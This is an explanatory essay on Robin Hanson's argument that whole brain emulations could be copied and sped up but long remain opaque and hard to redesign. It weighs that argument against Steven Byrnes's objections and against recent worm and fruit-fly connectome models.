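# Whole brain emulation: how far emulated human minds could be modified, and why they might long remain poorly understood

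## What a brain emulation is, and the argument that it would be hard to modify

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. It would answer questions as that person would have, and could be persuaded to take a job. Nobody has yet built one of a human being. Science fiction writers have long used the idea, usually calling it uploading. The neuroscientist Randal Koene coined the term "whole brain emulation" on a mailing list in 2000. He recalls in *The Transhumanist Reader*, edited by More and Vita-More, that he thought "uploading" was a better word for moving a mind than for the resulting model. The economist Robin Hanson shortens the term to "em".

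Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University, thinks people could copy emulations in great numbers and run them much faster than brains, but for a long time could change them only in small ways, because the builders would have copied the brain's parts without learning how those parts produce thought. In his view, they could not soon make the edits that anyone used to software would expect, such as removing a bad habit or adding someone else's knowledge of Chinese.

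### Scan, cell models and computing power

Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the basic procedure as scanning a brain in detail, writing a software model from the scan, and running the model on hardware good enough for it to act essentially as the brain did. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk at the Singularity Summit, lists similar requirements: a fine scan, a model of every type of brain cell, and a lot of fast, parallel computing.

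The scan has to record which neurons connect to which, a map that neuroscientists call a connectome. Calum Chace writes in *Surviving AI* that the human brain has about 85 billion neurons with perhaps a thousand connections each, or some 85 trillion connections in total. This map alone would not be enough, because two synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another) may join the same kinds of cell and still differ in strength. Hanson therefore asks for fine chemical as well as spatial resolution.

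A cell model is a mathematical rule for how a brain cell or synapse turns inputs into outputs and changes its own state. It can be written as two functions for each type of unit. If a unit is in state s and receives inputs x, it sends out the signal g(s, x) and moves into state f(s, x). The function f must include plasticity, the changes in synapses and cells that allow a brain to learn and remember. An emulation without plasticity might wake up as the right person, but it could never form a lasting memory. The scan supplies everything else: each unit's type, its state at the moment of scanning, and a list of which units send signals to which. The computer then applies f and g to every unit repeatedly. Neither the functions nor the wiring list contains an entry for grief or for knowing how to drive.

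Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, argued that good enough rules of this kind should exist because ordinary physics and biochemistry act locally and in finite detail, and because a brain's states are stable under small disturbances. The rules might still be hard to find. The units could be cells, synapses or clusters of cells, provided each has a limited set of internal states and limited ways of interacting with its neighbors. The model must produce the same general behavior as the brain, but it doesn't have to match the brain event by event.

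Hanson expected that a model with some important detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, would probably go mad or attempt suicide. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* more recently listed what a viable emulation must include: the wiring, certain non-neuronal cells and hormones, neural activity, and plasticity. No existing model includes all of these.

In 1994, Hanson assumed as an example that running one mind at the speed of a brain takes 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits of fast memory. More hardware would run the same mind faster. The speed-up is the ratio of subjective time, which is time as the emulation experiences it, to calendar time. At a speed-up of 1,000, an emulation would live through a year in just under nine hours. Hanson leaves aside whether it would feel anything, since his argument concerns only what emulations would do.

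### Porting a program nobody has read

Hanson argues that engineers could do all this without a theory of the mind, and he supports this with a comparison to old software. Suppose a program runs only on an obsolete computer and its owner wants it on a new one. In an interview with John Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson said the owner could watch the old program, guess how it works, and write a new one that works the same way. Or the owner could write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one so that the old program can run on it. Whoever writes the emulator has to know the old machine's language, meaning the basic instructions its processor carries out, such as adding two numbers or fetching a stored value, but doesn't need to understand what the program does with those instructions. James Miller makes the same point in *Singularity Rising* with Atari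 games. Once he had an emulator, he could play any of them without knowing why one had blue dots.

In the comparison, the signaling behavior of cells and synapses is the machine language, and the cell models are the emulator. The program is everything the scan records about the particular person. Writing an AI from scratch corresponds to the first way, which requires working out what the program does.

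The owner of a game emulator can also save the game at any moment, start ten copies from the same point, and run them at double speed. With luck, the owner can change one stored number to give the player ninety-nine lives. But turning the game into a different and better one requires knowing how it works, and the emulator doesn't provide that knowledge. Hanson expects people to be in roughly this position with emulated minds.

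A mind is *opaque* if people can run and copy it but nobody knows how its parts produce its abilities. Hanson's stock example in 1994 was an uploaded contract lawyer. She would be opaque if a firm could start a thousand copies of her without knowing what in the model makes her good at contracts.

A *tweak* is a small change that leaves the mind's organization as it was, though its effect may be large. Strengthening one chemical signal throughout the lawyer's brain model, much as a drug might in a living brain, would be a tweak. A *redesign* changes the organization by adding, removing or merging large parts. An example would be taking two copies of the lawyer that had spent a year on different cases and combining them into one lawyer who remembers both years.

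*De novo AI* is artificial intelligence that people build or train without copying a particular brain, such as a language model trained on text. Hanson mostly had in mind software written by hand. His book describes AI research as a half-century of attempts to directly and explicitly design and write software that does what brains do.

### From the 1994 essay to *The Age of Em*

Hanson began the 1994 essay, first published in the magazine *Extropy*, by saying that the brain is one of the most complex systems known and that designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever face. This was his impression from nine years of AI research, and he noted that many AI researchers disagreed. If it was right, computers might match the brain's raw power well before anyone could program them to think. Porting a mind from a brain to a computer would then be a profitable way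 to get a thinking machine without knowing how to program one.

Hanson first makes the argument about humans in general, before he introduces uploads. He suggests that because our understanding of the brain is limited, people "would not be highly modified". Whatever they added on the outside, they would keep the same sorts of motivation and ability inside. He noted that even evolution has mostly left the brain's old complex systems alone and added new modules around them. Near the end of the essay he applies the same limit to uploads, naming two developments that would end the upload era: human-level AI at a competitive hardware cost, and enough knowledge of the brain's high-level organization to modify it substantially, perhaps by merging distinct copies or splitting off "partials", which are pieces of a mind. Until then the era might last a long time, at least for uploads running at high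 speed.

Hanson thought crude changes would be possible in the meantime. An experimenter could give an upload the equivalent of a psychoactive drug, or even torture it, then restore its exact starting state and try something else. Hanson did not advocate this, and he suspected that nobody would need to do it, because human values already vary so much that investors could get the workers they wanted by choosing whom to copy. He also expected some value drift, meaning unintended change in what a mind wants, as uploads aged or adjusted to hard circumstances. He thought early uploaders could probably not create a baby's brain from scratch, or scan a child's brain and then model its development correctly.

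By 2012 Hanson had made this idea an assumption of his analysis. He told his Singularity Summit audience to treat each emulation as a "big opaque black box" that one either uses or does not. Under this assumption, nobody could mix parts from several minds, merge two copies that had diverged, or extract the part that handles music and use it alone. He described this as a simplification that limited the analysis to an early era. When a listener asked whether everyone would merge into one great individual, he answered that something like that would probably happen eventually, "but not yet."

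Hanson sets out the argument in full in *The Age of Em* (2016, revised and enlarged in 2018). In the chapter on assumptions, he supposes that people can emulate brains, copy the emulations and run them at different speeds. He also supposes that complex brains remain so poorly understood that nobody can usefully reorganize an emulation beyond a limited set of tweaks. Hanson guesses from the pace of past economic eras that the era of emulations would last a calendar year or two. The typical emulation in the book runs at about 1,000 times human speed, so it would experience one or two thousand subjective years in that time.

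The opacity of emulations was an expectation in 1994, a simplification in 2012, and an assumption supported by a reason in 2016. Hanson is more confident in some parts of the scenario than in others. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, his reply to a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, he claims expertise on what would follow if cheap emulations were the next great social change, but less on how likely that is. He told Horgan that a scenario deserves a book if it has at least a one percent chance of happening, and that this one does.

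### What the book permits and what it excludes

In the book, copying is limited only by the price of hardware, the law and the emulation's own wishes. A copy starts with the original's memories and habits and then diverges. Many copies are made for a short task and end when it is done. Speed is nearly as unrestricted, since Hanson takes the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, probably from a millionth of human speed up to a million times human speed. An emulation's surroundings and its body, whether virtual or robotic, can be almost anything. Hanson also allows a limited kind of mind reading, in which one emulation puts areas of its brain into the same activation states as the matching areas of another's and so picks up the other's surface thoughts.

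Tweaks are the only changes to the mind itself on this list. In his chapter on labor, Hanson argues that by the time employers can choose among emulations of 1,000 people and 1,000 useful mind tweaks, almost all wages will have fallen to within a factor of about four of the cost of hardware and supporting utilities. He uses the figure of 1,000 tweaks to make an argument about wages, and it isn't a count of known ways to improve a brain. In *Variations*, the book's chapter on how the era changes over time, he expects an early burst of exploration, after which the stock of feasible tweaks grows slowly and perhaps adds little value. Peter McCluskey (2016), in a review also titled *The Age of Em*, reports that Hanson allows for tweaks that at most double IQ before returns diminish.

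The exclusions are the same as in the 2012 talk. Copies that have lived apart are not merged, and nobody runs a useful fragment of a mind or builds a new mind from parts of several. Large psychological changes are also excluded. The emulations are an unusual selection of people, and copies of about 1,000 originals earn most of the wages. They still fall in love and gossip, and nearly all of them remain close to the range of personalities and feelings found among humans now.

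Emulations in the book also age, which shows how much the assumption rules out. Their minds grow inflexible with experience, and within a few subjective centuries they can no longer compete with younger ones. An emulation's owners can restore an earlier saved copy, but that copy lacks everything the emulation has learned since. They cannot make the old mind flexible again while keeping its knowledge, because nobody knows how the two are connected. So old emulations retire, usually to a much slower and cheaper speed.

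### The argument as five premises

Hanson never sets his reasoning out as a numbered proof, but it comes apart fairly cleanly into five claims.

1. People can build an emulation from cell models and a scan alone.
2. Intelligence depends on so many interlocking parts that understanding it comes slowly.
3. Without that understanding, only small changes to a mind help, and trial and error does not fill the gap.
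4. Copying an emulation and speeding it up need no such understanding.
5. Neither that understanding nor de novo AI arrives soon after emulations do.

The conclusion is a long period of fast but recognizably human minds.

Premise 1 applies the porting comparison to brains. Hanson adds in *Reply to Jones on Ems* that any signal processor has to keep its few important variables separate from the rest of its physics, which the physicist Richard Jones disputes. In *Critical take on The Age of Em* (2016), a mailing-list exchange with Rafal Smigrodzki, Hanson supports premise 2 by comparing the brain to decades-old "spaghetti" code.

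Premise 3 concerns whether large changes would help. Anyone with access to the file could make such changes, for example by deleting a tenth of an emulation's synapses or wiring its visual areas to its memory, but Hanson claims that people who did so without knowing what the parts do would nearly always make the emulation worse. Premise 4 follows from what an emulation is, since copying one means copying a file, and speeding one up means applying the same functions more times per second. For premise 5, which concerns dates, Hanson relied on the slow progress that veteran AI researchers reported to him. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he projected from those reports that human-level software would take two to four centuries.

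The parts of the conclusion do not all rest on the same premises.

| Part of the conclusion | Premises it rests on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emulations exist while minds are still opaque | 1 and 2 | The builders need no theory of the mind, and nobody has found one by other means |
| They are numerous and fast | 1 and 4 | Once one emulation exists, more hardware gives more copies or more speed |
| They stay recognizably human | 1, 2 and 3 | They start as copies of people, and nobody can usefully take them far from there |
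| The period is long | 4 and 5 | No rival or redesign ends it early, and the speed-up stretches it for those who live in it |

Premise 1 also matters to the claim about modification. If engineers needed a good theory of the mind to get any emulation to work, they would already know how to redesign the first one, and there might be no period when emulations existed but were poorly understood.

Emulations would stay human only if premises 2 and 3 are both true. If blind experiment worked well enough, an experimenter who barely understood emulations could still improve them by testing a million random alterations on a million copies and keeping the best. The failure of blind experiment would hardly matter if people came to understand emulations quickly.

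Premise 5 combines the claims that people will be slow to learn how to redesign an emulation and that de novo AI will also be slow to develop. Premise 2, that intelligence is hard to understand, supports the first claim fairly directly. It supports the second only if making de novo AI takes the same understanding. Hanson could assume so in 1994 because by AI he meant the problem of designing intelligent systems from scratch. If the first claim is wrong, an early theory of the brain would let people turn emulations into something other than human. Early de novo AI would leave emulations as opaque and as human as before, but employers would have less reason to run them.

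## Whether a brain can be copied without being understood

Hanson thinks cell models and a scan would be enough, and he bases this on what brains evolved to do. In *The Age of Em* he writes that a brain's main job is to turn incoming signals into outgoing signals and changes of state, and that evolution shaped brains to do this reliably and efficiently. A neuron also has to feed itself and repair its membranes, and such processes involve far more physical variables than signaling does. If these processes often disturbed the signals, the brain would work badly. Hanson therefore expects the variables that carry signals to be fairly isolated from the others, so a modeler who finds them can ignore the rest of the cell.

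His evidence is that artificial ears and eyes work without reproducing most of the biology of the organs they replace. He adds that most brain signals seem to be spikes, brief electrical pulses that are easy to distinguish from a cell's other activity. Since cells are small and made of ordinary atoms, he thinks that within a millennium at most, people will know in detail how cells handle signals. He treats a brain's signal processing as the sum of what its cells do, so combining working models of every cell would produce a working model of the brain.

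Artificial ears and eyes are weaker evidence than they seem. The engineers who design an artificial ear know what an ear is for and can ask the wearer what she hears, and her living brain does the rest of the processing. Someone modeling a patch of brain with no known purpose has none of these advantages. The argument also leaves open how many signal-carrying variables there are and how quickly they change. A slow chemical signal between cells might be as well isolated as a spike and still be missing from the modeler's list of variables.

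### Three mechanisms a modeler could miss

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies what parts of the brain do, collected cases of this kind in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). He agrees that the first step is to map a human connectome, but doubts that researchers could then produce a person by measuring how each type of neuron turns inputs into outputs and wiring together models of those neurons.

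One of Byrnes's cases is the release of milk. While young animals suckle, neurons in the mother's hypothalamus that make the hormone oxytocin fire together in a burst every few minutes. Each burst releases a pulse of oxytocin into the blood, which makes the milk flow. Researchers did not know what synchronized the cells, since neither synapses nor electrical junctions linked them. Byrnes draws on a book by Gareth Leng, whose group worked on the problem. Leng writes that building the explanation took another twenty years after the experiments that defined the question. In Leng's 2008 computer model, the cells release oxytocin and endocannabinoids from their dendrites, the branches through which neurons normally receive signals. These chemicals then spread through the tissue to neighboring cells.

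A connectome does not record such a link between oxytocin cells, because nothing physically joins them. A modeler who relied on the wiring and the usual account of dendrites would build oxytocin cells that never fired in synchrony. But someone who wanted only the function could describe it in one line, as a pulse of oxytocin released every few minutes during suckling.

An animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later may come to avoid that food, but the aversion doesn't form if the sickness follows within seconds or minutes, or only after days. Byrnes cites a 2015 paper by Adaikkan and Rosenblum, who found a likely mechanism in neurons of the insular cortex. A new taste sets off two molecular processes that begin 15 to 30 minutes later. One winds down after about three hours and the other after about eight. Nausea that arrives while they are active can presumably act on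 cells that the taste has already marked.

In the notation of the previous section, the state s of these neurons has to include a trace of something that happened hours ago. Researchers who stimulated such a cell and recorded it for a few seconds would get different responses to the same input and not know why. Few people would mind if an emulation lacked taste aversion. But Byrnes suspects that similar processes make it easier to use an idea you were thinking about three hours ago than an idea you last considered yesterday, and an emulated scientist might need that ability.

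Byrnes's most general case concerns receptors, the molecules through which a cell responds to chemical signals. Ionotropic receptors, which immediately let ions into or out of the neuron, are easy to model. Metabotropic receptors start a chain of reactions inside the cell that can have almost any effect and take almost any length of time. The reactions may change which genes are active, how much of another signaling chemical the cell makes, or the rule by which its synapses strengthen and weaken. The update rule f for such a cell would have to cover all of this. Byrnes thinks experimenters would have to trace these reactions for every neuron that has metabotropic receptors, though he says he is no expert on them.

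### Knowing what a part is for

These cases are compatible with Hanson's claim that signals are isolated, since oxytocin drifting between dendrites is also a signal. But they make it doubtful that a modeler could list every signal by studying one cell type at a time.

Byrnes's main point is that omissions from a brain simulation are hard to find without understanding the brain. If a simulated region behaves oddly, researchers who know what the region does can compare its output with what it should be, look for the missing ingredient, and judge whether a shortcut would do instead. Without that knowledge, they can see that the model doesn't match the data but can't tell which of its many simplifications is to blame. Even a good match would leave them unsure, because they wouldn't know how close a match the rest of the brain requires.

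Byrnes applies this to memory. A few scientists hold that neurons store lasting information in the cell nucleus, for instance by changing which genes are active. He sides with the majority, who think human learning happens mainly in and around synapses, but he doesn't think a model can leave out the nucleus. He is also unsure whether anyone can measure gene activity in slices of human brain. Someone who understood the role of gene activity in a given region could work out how leaving it out would affect the model.

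The oxytocin researchers took decades to get the behavior right by repeated measurement, even though their cells were unusually easy to reach and they knew what behavior to aim for. Hanson's millennium would give the builders of an emulation plenty of time to keep measuring too, but they might not know where to look. If an emulated person woke up confused, they would know that something was wrong, but the fault could lie in any of the cell types.

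Hanson's approach would still save work if brains build many different circuits from a few standard parts. Byrnes doubts that the parts are so few. In the thalamus, a structure called a synaptic triad connects three neurons instead of the usual two, and one of them sends its output through a dendrite. In the brain's daily clock, non-neuronal cells called astrocytes turn genes up and down over hours and influence when an animal is active. Byrnes estimates that the brain has at most a few thousand functional components, because the genome has only about 20,000 protein-coding genes to specify the brain's design and build the rest of the body. Characterizing the cells could therefore be as much work as finding out what the circuits do.

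### Two kinds of source code

Byrnes illustrates the difference by imagining an emulation's source code. If the emulation is built Hanson's way, the code is a list of neurons' properties and connections that runs to billions of lines. One entry, for example, would be that neuron 782384364 has certain properties and connects to neuron 935783951 through a certain type of synapse.

The code of an emulation built Byrnes's way resembles an unusually complicated machine learning project. It contains learning algorithms that a programmer can read, with variables named "value function" or "prediction error vector". The scan supplies the starting contents, which are enormous tables of numbers that hold one person's experience, beliefs and desires. Byrnes expects these tables to be illegible.

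Hanson's larger argument depends heavily on whether people end up with the readable code or the long list. Whoever owned the readable code could try training a new mind with ten times as many neurons in its cortex, or with different innate drives, and either would be a redesign by the definitions used here. Byrnes would prefer the long list on safety grounds, because its owner could only run it, but he doesn't believe it can be built.

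### Training a network on recorded behavior

A commenter on Byrnes's post, who had been in a workshop group on "Lo-Fi Uploading", proposed avoiding both routes. The inputs and outputs of any system carry indirect information about its structure, so a large enough artificial network trained to reproduce them should recover some of that structure. The group would begin with a mouse in a laboratory full of cameras and sensors. They would train a network to move a simulated mouse body just as the real mouse moves, then train a second network to predict the first one's settings from a brain scan. The commenter thought neuroscience would help but wasn't strictly necessary.

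If this worked, people would have copied a mind without understanding it, as the premise requires. But behavior may not contain enough information. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably invent a memory. An emulation would either recall the event or report that it couldn't. They call the diary model a simulation because it matches outputs without reproducing their causes. They reserve "emulation" for a model that matches outputs by running the same internal causal processes, down to some chosen level of detail.

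Recording neurons yields more information than watching behavior. Simeon and colleagues trained several kinds of artificial network on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions held up for about 20 time steps of roughly 0.7 seconds each. They estimate that reaching 180 steps, or about two minutes, would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Worms of one species have very similar nervous systems, so a team can pool data from thousands of them, but nobody can record thousands of copies of one person. Schons, writing for Asimov Press, expects the first human brain models to be generic because their makers will have to combine data from many people. He considers copying one person's memories and character, which Hanson's scenario requires, a further and more speculative step.

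### The worm

The usual test case for copying a nervous system is *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimeter long with 302 neurons. White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after fifteen years of work. Researchers have since mapped about ten more individuals, but no model yet reproduces everything the worm does.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, simulates the worm from its ion channels up to its muscles and gets it to crawl. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the simulated neurons to the body but not back, so the worm can't react to what it touches. BAAIWorm, introduced in 2024, sends signals in both directions. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags toward an attractive chemical much as a real one does. Its makers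 had electrical recordings from only five representative neurons to check their cell models against, and they adjusted the properties of the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings.

No model of the worm includes neuropeptides, a large family of signaling molecules, although the worm's genes encode more than 300 of them. An experiment by Randi and colleagues suggests that this is a serious gap. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one after another while imaging the others, to measure how signals travel between 23,433 pairs. Even in this nervous system of only 302 neurons, signals often took different routes from those predicted from the wiring, because some of them travel outside the synapses, as oxytocin does.

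Schons blames a shortage of data. A crawling worm swings its head by almost twice the head's width every second, and it twists its body into shapes that tracking software can't follow. The best recordings cover about half of the neurons in a worm held still, and under a third in one that moves freely. On this view, the worm doesn't yet count against Hanson, because nobody has properly tested his method. A project that Haspel and colleagues proposed in 2023 would in effect do so. They want to stimulate every neuron systematically, work out how each turns inputs into outputs, and simulate the worm's full range of behavior from the results. They expect to need thousands of hours of experiments.

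Byrnes is cautious about the worm, saying that he doesn't know the details and that davidad, a researcher who worked on uploading worms, remains hopeful about uploading humans. His better example is the group of about thirty neurons that drives rhythmic movements in a lobster's stomach. Biologists know how these neurons connect and have recorded from them for decades. Yet according to a history of neuroscience that Byrnes quotes but has not checked, they still can't fully say how the circuit produces its rhythms, and lack of access to the neurons is a poor explanation for that. Hanson's argument only requires reproducing a circuit, though, which may be easier than explaining it.

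### The fruit fly

Work on the fly gives Hanson's view more support. In October 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published the wiring of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model using about the simplest cell model there is. Each neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks the total away, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that Shiu's team gave every neuron the same settings. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, which they found by trial and error.

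When Shiu's team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly feed. Experiments on living flies later confirmed many of the model's predictions about feeding and grooming. The model contained no information about what its neurons were for. In this case, at least, the wiring and a crude rule worked as Hanson says they should.

The fly is a favorable case, however. Mineault notes that its wiring varies little between flies and directly produces much of their behavior, whereas learning shapes far more of what the mammalian cortex does. The model also reproduced only a few reflexes, with most of the virtual brain silenced so that it wouldn't interfere with feeding.

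In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks toward food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, and eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The team joined Shiu's brain model to an existing simulated fly body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model runs, and the software reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. One sets walking speed, two steer, and another triggers feeding. The team chose by hand how strongly these neurons affect the body. Signals from a model of the fly's visual system also enter the brain model, but the team calls them somewhat "decorative" because they have little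 influence on what the fly does.

The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston objects in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* that the simulated body produces most of the behavior viewers admire. It came with controllers that could already make it walk and groom. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command such as "go forward" into coordinated steps, and Eon simulated none of them. He argues that a three-line script would have produced much the same video by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk.

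Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected the wiring of the worm to the body of a fly and used reinforcement learning to train the connection until the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia research campus, suspects that any random network attached to the body in this way might do as well, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded that Eon's fly was not a full copy and said he might prefer to call it an "embodied model". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation had privately advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Hanson, also an adviser to Eon, reposted Hayworth's comment.

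In September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, by Januszewski and Jain, announced a better map, the complete wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Google made it with the Janelia campus and others. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and gives modelers the nerve cord that Eon's fly lacked. Hobbyists soon used the map to play Doom and Super Mario 64. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, for example, had overlearned a single song and made little use of what it saw.

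### Values that the wiring leaves out

A map of connections doesn't show how excitable a neuron is, how strong each synapse is, or how fast it changes. Modelers often set these values by adjusting them until the model works. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, tested how much this matters using the mushroom body, the part of a fly's brain that stores memories of odors. Liu trained a model on sixty odors in sequence, each paired with a reward or a punishment, measured how well it remembered them, and then compared the fly's real output wiring with a shuffled version.

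When Liu gave the real and shuffled wiring each their own best settings, the real wiring scored 0.09 higher in accuracy. When he allowed only settings consistent with measurements from living flies, the shuffled wiring scored higher by the same amount. With the mix of active cells inferred from brain imaging, the model with the real wiring failed to learn. Since flies do learn, something must be wrong with the model, and a modeler who had tuned it until it worked would never have found out. Other results held under every method Liu tried. For example, the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing always needed its real layout.

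The maps contain errors too. Liu cites *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026), in which Yad and Nabila compared reconstructions of that compass circuit. Two reconstructions can differ about as much as two flies do, and the differences can stop a trained model from working. The same would be true of a human scan, where the purpose of making a copy is to preserve the differences between individuals.

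### Which models can learn

Shiu's model keeps every synapse fixed, so nothing that happens to it has a lasting effect, and a person emulated this way would form no new memories. Eon's team says that plasticity and learning are also largely missing from its fly.

Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, added one form of learning to Shiu's model. He let 18,674 connections change, all from cells that encode odors to cells that steer the fly toward or away from them. When dopamine arrives during an odor, it weakens the connections from the active odor cells, as it does in living flies. After 30 pairings of an odor with punishment, the cells that promote approach responded to it at 0.3 spikes per second instead of 11.3, while their response to a second, unpunished odor changed little. The model could then learn to avoid the second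 odor 85.5 percent as strongly as a model with no earlier training, and it kept most of the first memory.

Asis lists everything he had to add by hand, which bears on Byrnes's objection. At first, the model could not distinguish odors. Different odors activated almost the same cells in the relay between the nose and the odor memory, with an average overlap of 0.961, where 1 means identical. In a living fly, some neurons in this relay also communicate through direct electrical contact, which the model could not represent. Asis reversed the effect of 44 of these neurons, and the overlap fell to 0.057. But then too few odor cells responded, so he made the connections leading to them eight times stronger.

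He recognized the fault because he knew that a fly's nose has to distinguish smells. Without that knowledge, he might have accepted a set of cells that responds alike to every odor as an accurate copy. His repair also shows that a working model proves little about its parts. Another programmer fixed the same fault by changing 151 cells, having decided that the map had misidentified their chemical signals.

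Asis's model had no pain sensors, so he delivered punishment by driving 12 dopamine neurons directly. He couldn't test learning from reward, because sugar activated none of the 307 dopamine neurons that should respond to it. When he discarded the weakest connections, learning a second odor eroded the memory of the first more than an equal period without training did. This result reversed when he kept all the connections, with the second odor eroding the memory less than the period without training.

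*A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) describes a network in which a map of the fly brain's wiring determines which neurons connect, and a training algorithm adjusts the strength of every connection until the network can add numbers such as 38 and 45. Real flies don't do this, and the result is more informative about training than about how a fly learns.

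| Model | What it simulates | What changes with experience |
|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | 136 worm neurons and a body | No learned behavior reproduced |
| Shiu's fly brain | About 139,000 neurons | Nothing |
| Eon Systems | Shiu's fly brain, joined to a body | Little or nothing |
| Asis | Shiu's fly brain with 18,674 changeable connections | Memories of punished odors |
| *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* | A network with the fly's wiring | Every connection, set by a training algorithm |

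Zanichelli and colleagues scored brain models of several species on ten dimensions and found none that did well on all of them. Their plasticity scale runs from a completely static network to one that grows and prunes its own connections, and Asis's fly model is still near the lower end.

### How anyone would test a copy

The field has no agreed standard for judging whether an emulation is faithful. One approach is to hold back some recordings of real neurons while building the model, then see whether the model predicts them. A benchmark of this kind has existed since 2025 for a larval zebrafish. Researchers recorded about 70,000 of the fish's neurons and then scanned its brain. Another approach is to put the model in a body and compare its behavior with the animal's, but Eon's fly shows that a capable body can easily make behavior look right even when the brain model is poor.

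Carboncopies, a nonprofit that promotes whole brain emulation, therefore wants testers to check that small circuits in an emulation show the rhythms biologists have measured in the real ones. Zeleznikow-Johnston asks whether Eon's fly has the moving bump of activity that a real fly uses to track its heading. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggests giving a randomly wired network the same task as a simple control. If that network does equally well, the test can't detect any contribution from the real wiring. Testers can also silence or stimulate particular neurons in both the model and the animal and compare the responses, which are harder to fake than ordinary behavior.

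All of these tests use knowledge of what some circuit does, many recordings of living neurons, or both. For people, the recordings are harder to get. The largest piece of human brain imaged at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimeter, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Scanning can in principle be extended to a whole brain, because preserved tissue lasts. But Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain will remain extremely hard for the foreseeable future. If so, modelers would have to infer how human cells behave from their structure and chemistry, using rules learned in small animals.

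Scanning at this resolution also destroys the brain, so nobody can afterward put the same question to the original and the copy. A tester could still ask the copy about things that only the original knew and had written down, or give it a personality test that the original took earlier. But no test could show, even in principle, whether the copy's memory and character develop over the next ten years as the original's would have. That matters less to an employer who only needs the copy to be a competent lawyer.

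### What sort of understanding is needed

Hanson and Byrnes both think that builders must know how cells and synapses respond to their inputs. Byrnes also gives examples of slow and diffuse chemical signals that builders must understand, and the worm experiments suggest he is right. Builders would then need to know a great deal of biology, but they wouldn't need a theory of the mind, and Hanson could accept all of this.

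The fly models suggest that builders also need to know roughly what each circuit does. Shiu's team reproduced feeding and grooming without using such knowledge to build their model, though they relied on it to recognize success. Asis needed it to reproduce learning. More complete measurements could reduce the need. For example, a model built with recordings of the electrical contacts between odor neurons might not have needed repair. So far nobody has built a model that learns as an animal does from cell models and a scan alone, and the premise that these are enough looks doubtful.

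Neither side thinks builders would have to read the contents of a particular mind. Asis never needed to know what any single odor cell stood for, and in Byrnes's readable source code a person's memories and skills are still tables of numbers that nobody can interpret. Builders could therefore create Hanson's contract lawyer if they knew how her cortex learns and what her innate drives are, without knowing where her knowledge of contracts was or how to combine it with someone else's. They might be able to make her learn faster, or to change what she finds rewarding, but merging her with a copy that had spent a year on other cases would be about as hard as Hanson supposes.

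## Whether intelligence rests on many parts or a few principles

Hanson's second premise is that intelligence depends on so many interlocking parts that people will be slow to understand it. The premise combines three claims: the brain has many parts, the parts depend heavily on one another, and there is no short description of how it works. Having many parts doesn't by itself make a thing hard to understand. A memory chip has billions of parts, but an engineer can explain it in a few minutes because nearly all of them are copies of one simple cell, and each cell works the same way whatever the others store.

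The brain has many parts. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical description of the nervous system that treated every neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. Biologists have since found what Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) calls "astounding cellular diversity". Even so, a thousand laboratories could study a large number of cell types fairly quickly if each could study one type in isolation.

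They could not divide the work that way if the parts depended heavily on one another. Programmers call a system modular if a change to one piece forces few changes elsewhere. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, written after *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that brains are less modular than human-written software. They have identifiable parts, but the connections are dense everywhere, making the brain what he calls a "big tangled package" that is hard to break into smaller units that are still useful.

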